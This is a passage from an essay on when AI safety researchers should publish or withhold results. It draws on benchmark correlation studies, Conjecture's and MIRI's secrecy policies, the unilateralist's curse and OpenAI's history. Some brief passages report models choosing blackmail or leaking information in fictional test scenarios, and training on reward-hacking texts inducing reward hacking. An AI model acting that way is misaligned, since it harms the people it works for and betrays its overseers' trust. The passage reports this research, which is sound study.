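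The same work also attracted attention. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* admired Anthropic's papers but thought publishing them had been harmful because they inspired people to design better architectures. Another commenter there doubted that interpretability was more likely than other research to raise capabilities. A commenter on the case study hoped that capability researchers would switch to interpretability, which would make the attention useful.

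Interpretability may become more useful to developers if they can apply it during training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a member of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a plan to detect new structure in a model as it trains and use it to estimate how likely the model is to fail catastrophically. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate. A tool that could do this might also estimate how often a model will fail at programming, and companies could train the model to lower that estimate too. ARC still only hopes to develop this method, so it isn't evidence that interpretability research speeds up capabilities.

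### Safety benchmarks as targets

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that leaderboards encourage competition. If a model can climb a safety leaderboard just by being more capable, a company can train a larger model and call the higher score progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how often this is possible.

They gathered the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination on which the models differed most. This combination, which captured 70.8% of the variation, gave each model a capability score. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse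 of the other. For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. In the table, a higher score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
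| MT-Bench | Giving helpful answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting human-written attacks | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −87.5% |

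Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. Tests of what a model knows tended to correlate strongly with capability, while tests of how it behaves tended to have low or negative correlations. The researchers warned against relying on this pattern without measuring the correlation.

Their result shows that more capable models score higher, but it doesn't prove that working to raise the score makes models more capable. A company could raise its TruthfulQA score by training on lists of misconceptions and gain very little else. GPQA is the best evidence that a safety benchmark can become a target for capability work. Its creators hoped it would help people get reliable answers from AI systems that know more than their users. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) uses GPQA as half of its measure of a model's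 general knowledge. But companies would have found other hard science questions, so GPQA probably sped them up very little.

How a benchmark computes its score can matter as much as its questions. Ren and colleagues tested measures of calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while RMS calibration error had only a 20.1% correlation on the same questions. The Brier score includes a term that shrinks as a model gets more answers right, so a more accurate model can score better without being better calibrated.

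Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's actions are safe. Models' scores had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of general knowledge when safe and unsafe records were weighted equally, but 0.16 when the score counted only how often a model correctly judged safe records to be safe. On R-Judge's official measure, a model that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models they tested.

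Newer studies also show that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety tests meant to measure the same thing often ranked models quite differently. It also found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlates more with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

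More capable AI agents are sometimes less safe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes early evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. Among the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, those with more general knowledge were more likely to choose blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety. The sample is small, so this correlation could change with more models. In the same study, a correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests on seven models shrank to almost zero when the researchers included 18.

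A team's choice of which benchmark to publish matters more now that AI agents can work on raising a score by themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to work on sycophancy, and the agents made many attempts at little cost, each needing only an automatic score. Sycophancy is a fairly safe target because more capable models tend to be more sycophantic. If the target were ETHICS or TruthfulQA, the easiest way for the agents to raise the score might be to make the model more capable.

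### Estimating the acceleration

A team can estimate how much a publication would speed up AI with a simple formula:

acceleration = time by which publication precedes independent discovery × share of frontier progress that depends on it.

Suppose a team publishes a method 12 months before anyone else would have found it, and 2% of frontier progress during those months depends on it. The acceleration is 12 months × 2% = 0.24 months, or about seven days. The table gives the acceleration for other guesses.

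| Time before independent discovery | 0.2% of progress | 2% of progress | 10% of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 hours | 2 days | 9 days |
| 12 months | 18 hours | 7 days | 37 days |
| 36 months | 2 days | 22 days | 110 days |

The largest figure in the table is 600 times the smallest, even though none of the inputs is absurd. A team that gets both guesses wrong by a factor of three will get the result wrong by a factor of nine.

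The share of progress is usually harder to guess, and people can easily set it too high. If 50 papers a year each accounted for 2% of progress, together they would account for all of it, leaving nothing for other work. Christiano similarly objected that Habryka's estimate gave one cause so much credit that all the causes together would add up to far more than the total. Shares can add up to more than 100%, because two discoveries can both be necessary for the same advance, but the objection still suggests that a typical safety paper contributes much less than 2%.

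The formula fits the earlier cases reasonably well. A few tenths of a percent of Christiano's four years at OpenAI is three to six days, in line with his own guess. For RLHF to have sped up AI by the four to eight weeks that Habryka's figures imply, a 12-month head start would have had to account for 8–15% of all progress. If H3 came a year early and contributed 0.1%, it sped up AI by about nine hours.

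Short timelines reduce the acceleration when an idea takes a long time to reach a frontier model. To illustrate Soares's point with numbers, suppose AGI is 24 months away and a new theory needs 18 months to influence how companies train. The theory can speed up progress for only the last six months, and at 2% the acceleration falls to less than four days. If AI agents cut the 18 months to three, the full 12-month head start counts again, and the acceleration returns to seven days. So a team that expects AI to automate research soon can't assume that its theoretical work will come too late to be dangerous.

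The formula leaves out the benefit to alignment research, and also the money and people that a result attracts, which were a large part of Habryka's complaint about ChatGPT. If the method would save alignment researchers a month of work that they have to finish before AGI arrives, publishing it gives them a net gain of about 23 days when 2% of progress depends on it, and a net loss of about six days when 10% does.

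## Deciding what to publish and to whom

These gains and losses depend on what a team releases. A single project can produce a scientific idea, working code, a safety technique and evidence of what a model can do, and the team can publish some of these while keeping the rest private. The philosopher Nick Bostrom weighed the release of each separately in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017).

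| Openness about | Effect Bostrom expected | His judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Science and code | Rivals draw level, and the leader can no longer afford to pause | Costs little while advanced AI is far off, but much more near the end |
| Safety techniques | Other developers can use them, and outsiders can help improve them | Good, if they reveal little else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare, but rivals may race harder | Mixed |
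| Goals, plans and governance | Rivals who find the goals acceptable have less reason to hurry | Generally good |

Bostrom worried mainly that sharing science and code would make the race between AI developers closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in computing power and data, and the leader has little time to spare for safety work. He gave less weight to openness speeding up AI because he expected that effect to be modest.

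His condition on safety techniques is harder to meet than it looks, as RLHF showed. Openness about goals calms rivals only if they can accept those goals, so a team can't reassure them by announcing a pivotal act against them.

Bostrom also argued for letting outsiders see safety work in particular. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because a weak model fails visibly and an unsafe one may not. Outsiders may also care more about the public good than a company's own staff do. He allowed that this second argument could reverse for an exceptionally altruistic group, because less conscientious outsiders might dilute its focus. Small safety teams tend to see themselves as that exception, but a well-meaning team can be as wrong about its system as anyone else, so it still needs outsiders to look for its mistakes.

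A small team also benefits from other developers' openness, which is awkward if it keeps its own ideas secret. If every developer had to make all the discoveries alone, Bostrom expected a group's chance of winning to grow faster than its size. If everyone shares and the winner adds one last idea, the chance grows roughly in proportion to size. Suppose 12 researchers compete with a single group of 1,188. Their chance is 1% if it is proportional to size, but about 0.01% if chances grow with the square of size. So 12 people who keep their own ideas secret but can read everyone else's are much better off than they would be if everyone kept their ideas secret.

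### When publication helps the defence

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether a publication gives more help to people who would misuse it than to people who would prevent the misuse. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. How much it helps defenders depends on how many people will work on a fix, whether one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

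By these tests, the case for publishing software flaws is strong. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and computers install it automatically. Attackers would probably have found the flaw themselves, so secrecy gains little. The case for publishing flaws in door locks is weak, because they are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. The case is weaker still for nuclear engineering, because publishing the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help defenders, such as people building bunkers.

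Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is often closer to the locks, because the weaknesses it exploits can be hard to fix. Criminals once used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that can't be patched and that few people would want to give up. Automatic detectors are only a partial defence. Tests of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, showed that articles which got past its detector were harder to catch afterwards. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication reduces security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They leave out the other benefits of open science, which may still outweigh the harm.

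Their analysis is mainly about deliberate misuse, but an appendix suggests asking the same questions about carelessness. In the AGI debate, the dangerous reader is a developer who would train a powerful system without aligning it, and the defence is a method of alignment. A faster way to train models then resembles the centrifuge, because it speeds up careful and careless developers alike and gives the careful ones no protection from the others. A method for detecting deception is more like a patch, although a company has to choose to install it. Its advantage over new locks is that only a few companies need to adopt it as long as frontier training costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If Byrnes is right that tens of thousands of groups will eventually be able to build AGI, that advantage will disappear.

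Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a popular excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This seems to conflict with the estimates of acceleration, which depend on how soon others would find a result. The estimates should include a rival who would discover the method and use it regardless. But if two careful teams each publish because they expect the other to, each is treating the other's choice as fixed when they could have agreed to wait.

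### Between full publication and silence

Teams often compromise by publishing a paper and withholding the code. Shevlane and Dafoe's account of who benefits from each kind of release suggests this is the wrong compromise for anyone worried about AGI. Code mostly helps less skilled readers, and trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model. A leading company can write its own code once it has the idea. Withholding the code therefore hampers students and small safety groups while doing little to slow the companies most likely to build AGI.

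Delaying publication works better against a leading company. If others would find a method on their own in 12 months, holding it back for nine months means that publishing it speeds them up by only three, which cuts the effect on AI progress by three-quarters. But safety researchers outside the team also have to wait those nine months, which is more than a third of the time they have if AGI is two years away.

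A team can instead show the result only to selected laboratories, but it becomes harder to keep secret as more people learn it. If five groups of 20 people learn a secret and each person has a 99% chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them do is 37%. Some researchers have proposed a network of people from different organisations who promise not to use shared insights to advance capabilities. This promise is easiest to keep for people whose employers don't build frontier models, but they are also the least able to use a method that must be part of a frontier training run.

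The most attractive option is to release the safety method without the capability result. If a team building a deception detector discovers why half of its training was wasted, it can publish the detector and leave out the discovery. This works only when the two can be separated. They couldn't be in the research on induction heads, because the explanation of how these heads work helped others design the H3 architecture.

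In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan thought the decision should vary by case, depending on how easily a result helps alignment compared with how much it helps capabilities. They worried most about basic findings on how networks work. They recommended publishing work with low capability potential widely, and showing work with high potential to a few trusted people and organisations first. One commenter replied that interpretability needs no special rule. In the commenter's view, researchers should hold back a result when they have a strong and specific suspicion about it, as physicists once did with some findings relevant to the atomic bomb, but not because of a vague sense that understanding is dangerous. Researchers following this view would publish far more. The two positions agree about results whose use is already obvious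 but differ over basic findings, where there is too little evidence to say who is right.

Publishing descriptions of how an AI might cause harm raises a different problem, because future AI systems may be trained on them. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu and colleagues, found that a model trained on texts about cheating on its objectives could become more inclined to cheat. *Consider keeping your threat models private* discusses sharing new threat models only with people well placed to act on them. That would leave researchers outside the main organisations working on outdated risks, and the new threat models would miss the corrections that public discussion provides. Keeping such texts out of training data would avoid both problems, but only if every important developer did it.

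### A written procedure

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is the most detailed attempt by a small safety company to make decisions about what to share routine. Conjecture, which opened in London that year, expected its alignment work to produce ideas for making AI more capable. The policy covers information that could bring AGI closer, but not embarrassing information. Conjecture designed it to stop staff from leaking information by accident, and left defence against spies to other rules.

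Conjecture labels every project secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. Named groups, which can include other laboratories, may know about a private one. Conjecture labels whole projects or code repositories because its staff can keep track of one secret more easily than a hundred. It doesn't tell everyone in the company its secrets because, if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping them all, the chance that all 30 do is only 21%.

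The project's leader and an "infohazard coordinator" choose a project's label together. The coordinator, who was the chief executive Connor Leahy, knows about every secret and private project. Anyone may ask for a project to start as secret, and Leahy has to justify a refusal. Each secret or private project has an access document that lists who knows about it and which facts they may mention more freely. Those facts only become private, so they still can't be posted on a public forum.

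Making a project less secret is much harder than making it more secret. Every member and the coordinator must agree before a project moves from secret to private. Making it public requires every member to agree again, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture named Yudkowsky, Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as examples of people it might ask, but none had yet confirmed. Someone who wants to make a public or private project secret mainly has to persuade the coordinator and, in most cases, the project's leader.

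Suppose a researcher called Ana is building a public tool that checks whether a model's written reasoning matches what happens inside it. She notices that some layers learn almost nothing in the first third of training, and that freezing them until later would save 15% of the cost. Under the rules, she treats this as dangerous until someone has checked it. She tells Leahy or her project leader in person, because a written message would leave a record. They keep the tool public but split the finding off as a secret project. They name three people in an access document and move her notes to a folder that only those three can open.

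A month later, at a conference, a stranger describes nearly the same idea. Ana may listen and learn how far the stranger has got, but she may not share her own finding, even if she will never have another chance. Conjecture considers the slowness of its process an advantage here. When a colleague needs the finding to fix a bug, Ana first asks the project's leader and then gives the other members a chance to object. If one of them does, Leahy decides.

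After six months, Ana wants to publish, because the finding would also let academic safety groups train larger test models on their budgets. All three members have to agree, and then the outside reviewers have to learn the finding to judge it. If four reviewers join the three members and each person is 95% reliable, the chance that the finding stays secret falls from 86% to 70%. Asking for advice therefore makes a leak more likely, even if the reviewers advise against publishing.

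The procedure specifies who decides but gives Ana no method for deciding. It doesn't require anyone to estimate the benefit to safety research or the time before others find the same trick, and it sets no expiry date for secrets. A simple improvement would be to record both estimates in the access document and review them at the quarterly meetings Conjecture already planned. The stranger at the conference, for example, should have led Ana to shorten her estimate of how long the secret was worth keeping.

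### Other people's secrets

A label binds the staff of one organisation, but researchers also hear ideas from people elsewhere who worry about different risks. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* proposes that listeners keep an idea private if the researcher who told them considers it an "exfohazard", meaning information that is harmless to the person who learns it but dangerous when it spreads. The rule applies even if the listener finds the fear silly.

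Alignment researchers disagree about nearly everything, and nobody knows who is right. The argument is that if people passed on whatever seemed harmless to them, they would eventually leak something that was in fact dangerous. Researchers would anticipate this and talk only to those who already agreed with them.

The rule covers only knowledge that someone has exclusively because a worried person shared it. Tamsin Leake, who co-founded the small alignment organisation Orthogonal, gave this reading in reply to a critic, and the post's author confirmed it. The critic had imagined Alice describing her research to someone, and Bob, who had nothing to do with the research, thinking it hazardous. On Leake's reading, the person Alice told is bound by Alice's judgment but not by Bob's. Taken literally, the rule would let anyone stop others from sharing an idea, even linear algebra, by declaring it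 dangerous.

The duty to keep quiet about an idea also ends once the listener would have found it alone. If someone hears an idea in March and would have found it in June, the duty lasts until June. The critic was satisfied, but thought ordinary good manners already covered the case, since people shouldn't repeat what they hear in confidence. That is nearly true, but the rule adds an end date. This is its weak point, because people are bad at judging what they would have thought of by themselves. A listener who was already close to the idea may stay silent too long out of courtesy, or may overestimate himself and speak too soon.

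Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, goes much further. She argues that almost any idea about AI is potentially dangerous to spread, because building an aligned superintelligence is harder than building an arbitrary one, and far more people with far more resources are attempting the latter. She also suspects that telling the public how powerful AI is does more harm than good, since some listeners will try to build it. Now that models can finish a week's work and investors are paying billions for new laboratories, there can't be many potential builders left who haven't heard. Her argument about research ideas has held up better, because the imbalance in people and money has grown. But keeping alignment ideas private simply because more people work on capabilities would also deprive the few people who work on alignment of each other's help, which would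 make the imbalance worse.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even teams that all want the best for the world will release too much if each of them decides alone. Suppose n groups hold the same dangerous result, and each has a probability p of wrongly judging that it should come out. The chance that one group keeps quiet is 1 − p. If their errors are independent, the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)ⁿ, so someone releases the result with probability

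1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If ten groups hold the same dangerous result and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes it is 65%. Since one publication makes the result public, the most optimistic group decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem after the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an object's value wins the auction and pays too much.

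One of their examples closely fits the debate about building AI. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. Other scientists could have released the same information, and some may have kept silent for the same reason. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told colleagues, which started the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

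The 65% figure assumes that the groups err independently. Alignment researchers read the same forums and talk to the same people, so ten groups may share one mistaken argument, in which case the chance of release is closer to 10%. The unilateralist's curse also requires several groups that are able to act. A team that is alone with its discovery (n = 1) can trust its own judgment as much as it normally would. This changes as others approach the same result, and the team usually can't tell when that is happening.

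Bostrom and colleagues discuss several remedies. The groups can share their evidence and reasoning, although this is awkward when the evidence is what they want to keep secret. Each group can also correct for the curse by itself. A team about to publish should imagine that nine other teams with the same result have decided not to, and ask whether it would still go ahead. In the paper's model, the correction is large even with few groups. If the values of potential initiatives and each group's errors both have a standard deviation of 1, each of two groups should act only when its own estimate of the benefit is above 0.54. With four groups, the threshold rises to 1.

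Otherwise, groups can give up some of their freedom to act. Any rule that picks one decision-maker removes the bias, even one that picks the tallest person, but existing institutions can offer a better way to decide. In 1974, American microbiologists stopped their research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 agreed on guidelines. Where no institution exists, the groups can vote. If they can't communicate, each can guess how a vote would go and act on that guess.

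The table compares voting rules for ten groups. In the middle column, the result is harmful and each group has a 10% chance of wrongly favouring release. In the last column, the result is useful and each group has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing release.

| Rule for release | Harmful result comes out | Useful result stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group may release | 65% | almost never |
| Two must agree | 26% | almost never |
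| Six must agree | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| All ten must agree | almost never | 65% |

Asking just one other group for consent removes more than half of the danger, making it the easiest precaution for a small team. Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem, because one mistaken objection can block a useful release. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the same problem in reverse and give the UN Security Council veto as an example. Conjecture's policy also allows a single objection to block a release. If a project has five members and each has a 10% chance of objecting by mistake, they will block a useful release 41% of the time before any outsider sees it.

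A team that withholds a result can still publish it next year, but it can't take back a publication, so some extra caution is sensible. This argument is weaker when timelines are short, because a safety method kept secret for a year may come out too late to matter.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the whole case for conformity. It notes that Bostrom and colleagues doubt whether their principle of conformity would have improved history, since much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would have lost a vote on the leak among people with access to the papers. The post also argues that people already face strong pressure to conform. Where caution matters most, as with weapons, it argues that the dangers are widely understood and altruists acting alone play a minor part.

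The argument is persuasive about science in general but weaker about AI research, because experts still disagree over which AI ideas are dangerous and many of the people who might publish them mean well. As one commenter noted, Ellsberg's colleagues had their own conduct to hide, so they weren't trying to serve the common good in the way the model assumes. Safety researchers more often share an aim and differ only in their estimates. Another commenter suggested that people should "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", forming their own judgments but deciding together. Independent judgment also makes a vote more informative, because if ten groups all defer to the same respected figure, their votes reflect only that person's opinion.

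### OpenAI's retreat from openness

OpenAI has tried nearly every position described here. In its founding announcement, in December 2015, it promised to strongly encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and to share any patents with the world. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk arguing at the time that spreading AI to as many people as possible would stop a small group from monopolising its power. The announcement set off a public argument. In August 2016, Krakovna described disagreement about openness both inside and outside the AI safety community (*Clopen AI*, 2016).

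OpenAI's leaders privately doubted full openness within weeks of founding the company. Scott Alexander had argued in *Should AI Be Open?* that publishing everything would help a reckless developer with enough hardware. In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever responded to that essay in an email to Musk and the other leaders, writing that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. In the meantime, he thought, sharing everything would help with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI released the exchange in 2024 during a legal dispute with Musk.

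This was Bostrom's option of starting open and closing later. As he pointed out, a company that reserves the right to close can't use its openness as a binding promise to share the benefits of AI. If Musk wanted to prevent a monopoly, the plan in the email removed the means of doing so. It's harder to call the change a deception after April 2018, when OpenAI announced in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing and make it more important to share safety, policy and standards research.

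OpenAI first withheld a major result for safety reasons in February 2019. It had trained GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible English, and feared that people would use it to produce fake news and reviews in bulk. It released a small version, then larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November. OpenAI called this staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security.

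Shevlane and Dafoe describe how critics used the same analogy against OpenAI. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model to show that withholding it was futile, and one of them pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one, he said that such models were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness. But security researchers wait so that the software's maker can write a patch, and no patch could fix the public's tendency to believe what it reads. The delay gave people time to study the model and get used to the idea. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but this doesn't show whether the caution worked or was unnecessary.

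When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it stopped describing its methods. It omitted the model size, hardware, training data and training method from the technical report, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered, and the same is true of Anthropic's redactions in 2026. OpenAI released open-weight models again in August 2025, but they weren't its strongest.

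As of 2026, the leading American companies share roughly what the charter predicted. They publish safety frameworks, test results for new models and a lot of safety research, but keep the weights and training methods of their best models secret. Some of the science they withhold still reaches the public through open models and papers from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

The companies share some things only with each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and in 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Telling a rival how a model can fail gives away little of a company's lead and may prevent an accident that would hurt both. Sharing a better training method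 would help the rival far more and protect nobody, so competition alone would push companies towards much the same policy that Bostrom recommended on safety grounds.

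## What secrecy does for a team and to it

A team of a dozen loses most of its critics when it stops publishing, whereas a company with thousands of employees can keep its training methods secret and still have plenty of people inside to criticise them. MIRI is the best-documented example of a small team doing this, because it explained its reasons and listed the drawbacks it expected, and former staff later described what working there was like.

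### MIRI's reasons

In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI announced a set of exploratory projects that would stay private until at least late that year. Its researchers couldn't tell how much this work might help people build AGI, and bringing AGI closer would leave less time for alignment. Privacy would also spare them from weighing the dangers of every new result.

In 2018, MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI called its work "deconfusion", by which it meant learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares's example is infinity, which baffled the best mathematicians of 1700 but which students can now learn to handle. MIRI hoped to do the same for ideas such as "optimization", partly by looking for a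 new foundation for machine learning that people could understand from the start.

MIRI was in a hurry and expected to progress faster if its researchers didn't have to explain and defend their intuitions to outsiders. Only a year earlier, it had thought that the benefits of writing up results often outweighed the time it took. The two views are compatible if half-formed ideas are much harder to write up than finished ones, which is roughly what Soares believed. He compared MIRI's research to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who recorded his work on electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. Most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce them to three lines of equations. But the comparison also counts against secrecy, because, as Soares notes, Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday. If Faraday had shown his work only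 to his own staff, one of them would have had to find the equations.

MIRI's researchers noticed themselves avoiding certain ideas. An insight about alignment may help someone build a more capable AI five or ten years later, and a researcher who intends to publish has to consider that before pursuing the idea. MIRI tried closed rooms and retreats where everyone knew that no idea would be shared outside without a slow approval process and the support of all present. Researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely there. These reports are evidence of how the work felt, but MIRI didn't compare the results. Retreats also remove ordinary distractions, which may explain some of the difference.

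Worrying about whether a result is safe to publish can take a lot of effort even when the worry is baseless. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that the institute "tried paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, and she described it as involving no practical engineering. Under the new policy, researchers could share such a result with each other first and assess the danger only if someone wanted to publish it.

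Soares also expected privacy to improve concentration, though he didn't think this mattered much by itself. He thought outsiders would lose little, because hardly any machine learning researchers used MIRI's theories. And he couldn't tell whether MIRI's insights would advance AI capabilities, which is why he gave the examples of interval arithmetic and probability theory.

The argument about haste matters most if AGI is near, while Soares's concern about capabilities matters most if AGI is far away. In 2017, MIRI's researchers together gave a medium-to-high probability to AGI not arriving by 2035. A team that does similar theoretical work today but expects AGI in two years can use MIRI's argument about haste, but not much of its argument about capabilities.

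### The price MIRI expected to pay

MIRI listed five costs and expected them to be substantial.

| Cost | MIRI's attitude in 2018 |
|---|---|
| It becomes harder to attract and assess new researchers | Would work hard to offset part of this |
| Researchers elsewhere don't benefit from MIRI's insights as they arise | Not very worried |
| MIRI gets less feedback from visitors and other scientists | Expected to pay in full |
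| Donors can't see whether the work deserves support | Expected to pay in full |
| Keeping secrets takes effort and strains relationships | Expected to pay in full |

Soares said MIRI hadn't adopted the policy years earlier because of these drawbacks. By 2018, it had more money and considered outreach less important. Secrecy therefore suits a team with a few donors who already trust it. One commenter later asked MIRI to list its outputs and its budget over several years, and argued that withholding most of the work might satisfy large private donors but was a poor way to raise money from the public.

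Lost feedback is harder to make up for with money. MIRI later said that its private research had largely failed. Secrecy may not have been the cause, since most attempts at a new theory fail, but outsiders who might have spotted a problem in the second year had no chance to.

### Secrecy between colleagues

A closed team can make up for some of this if its members criticise each other's work. MIRI assumed they would, because its policy was to share insights internally first and worry about the outside world later. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, remembers that this was often impossible there. She is describing the first phase of private research, before the 2018 policy, and former colleagues dispute parts of her personal account.

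Taylor (2021), in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, recalls that MIRI became very secretive around the time its leaders began to expect AGI sooner. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a training organisation with close ties to MIRI.) Many of her colleagues worked on secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. She and other researchers were told not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might have to reveal that it was secret. Instead, they were to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. She also says that people discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AGI would arrive, arguing that open discussion would bring it closer.

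Such a rule can cut off a large share of the conversations in a small team. Twelve researchers form 66 pairs. If they split into three secret projects of four, only 18 of those pairs can talk freely about their work. One executive, who is not an expert in all three projects, then has to notice which of the other 48 pairs would benefit from talking.

Taylor's follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), adds that the rules hid the information people needed to judge whether the rules were necessary. A researcher who doesn't know what a secret project has found can't argue that the finding is harmless. Taylor considers MIRI's secrecy one of several causes of a psychotic episode she had in October 2017. Others who knew the people involved, including the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, dispute her account of the causes.

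Soares replied that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but that he felt misunderstood in several of the conversations she described. None of his examples concerned the rule against asking. Another person who remembered the discussions said they began because some researchers wanted to do closed work. People agreed that a project's leader could keep its results and direction private, but the list of participants was more difficult. If most people say freely what they are doing, anyone who declines to answer reveals that they have a secret, so openness in one project can expose another.

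The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy found the internal secrecy more concerning than anything else in Taylor's account, though she accepted that an organisation may keep some secrets from some employees. Others thought the policy was normal. Armies and intelligence agencies share information only with people who need it for their work, and ordinary companies do the same with personnel complaints and unpublished profits. Even trustworthy people make mistakes, and these limits reduce the damage. Conjecture's labels work on the same principle, although Conjecture admitted that secrecy can hurt productivity.

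Taylor answered that the rule against asking protected only the names of people on secret projects, which would hardly help anyone build an AI. Her alternative was for MIRI to let people say that they had a secret project without saying which one. One reader suggested that researchers might have preferred a simple habit of silence to keeping track of what they could mention, but Taylor replied that the rule was compulsory. Her alternative seems better for a team doing early theoretical work. The stricter rule would make more sense for a team with a powerful system to protect, because a spy could use a list of the people who know its secrets.

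Organisations that handle classified material aren't an encouraging model for looking after staff. A commenter who had done classified work had the strong impression that employees who reported money or mental health problems risked losing their clearance, and so had good reason to hide those problems. Another commenter pointed out that a person under strain needs someone other than a manager to talk to about the work. In a team of twelve with strict internal secrecy, there may be no such person unless the founders plan for one.

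### Ideas that nobody can check

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who worked at Conjecture, entered the field believing in secrecy and turned against most of it after seeing it in practice. People who think their idea is dangerous don't show it to anyone who could tell them it's wrong. They rarely search the literature properly either, because they don't plan to pursue the idea. Millidge often heard about a supposedly hazardous discovery and later found that it had been in public machine learning papers for years, with mixed evidence that it worked. Even an idea that is missing from the literature may not be new, because failures are hard to publish and several doctoral students may already have tried it without success.

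Suppose one in 50 ideas that seem dangerous to a team would work at scale. If the team keeps all 50 secret, it hides 49 useless ideas to protect the one that works. If it first tests each idea with an experiment that recognises 90% of working ideas and wrongly approves 10% of useless ones, it would keep about six secret, with a 10% risk of releasing the one that works. But the experiments are themselves capabilities research, which Millidge says people in the field often look down on, and a team that declines to run them never learns how often it is wrong about which ideas are dangerous.

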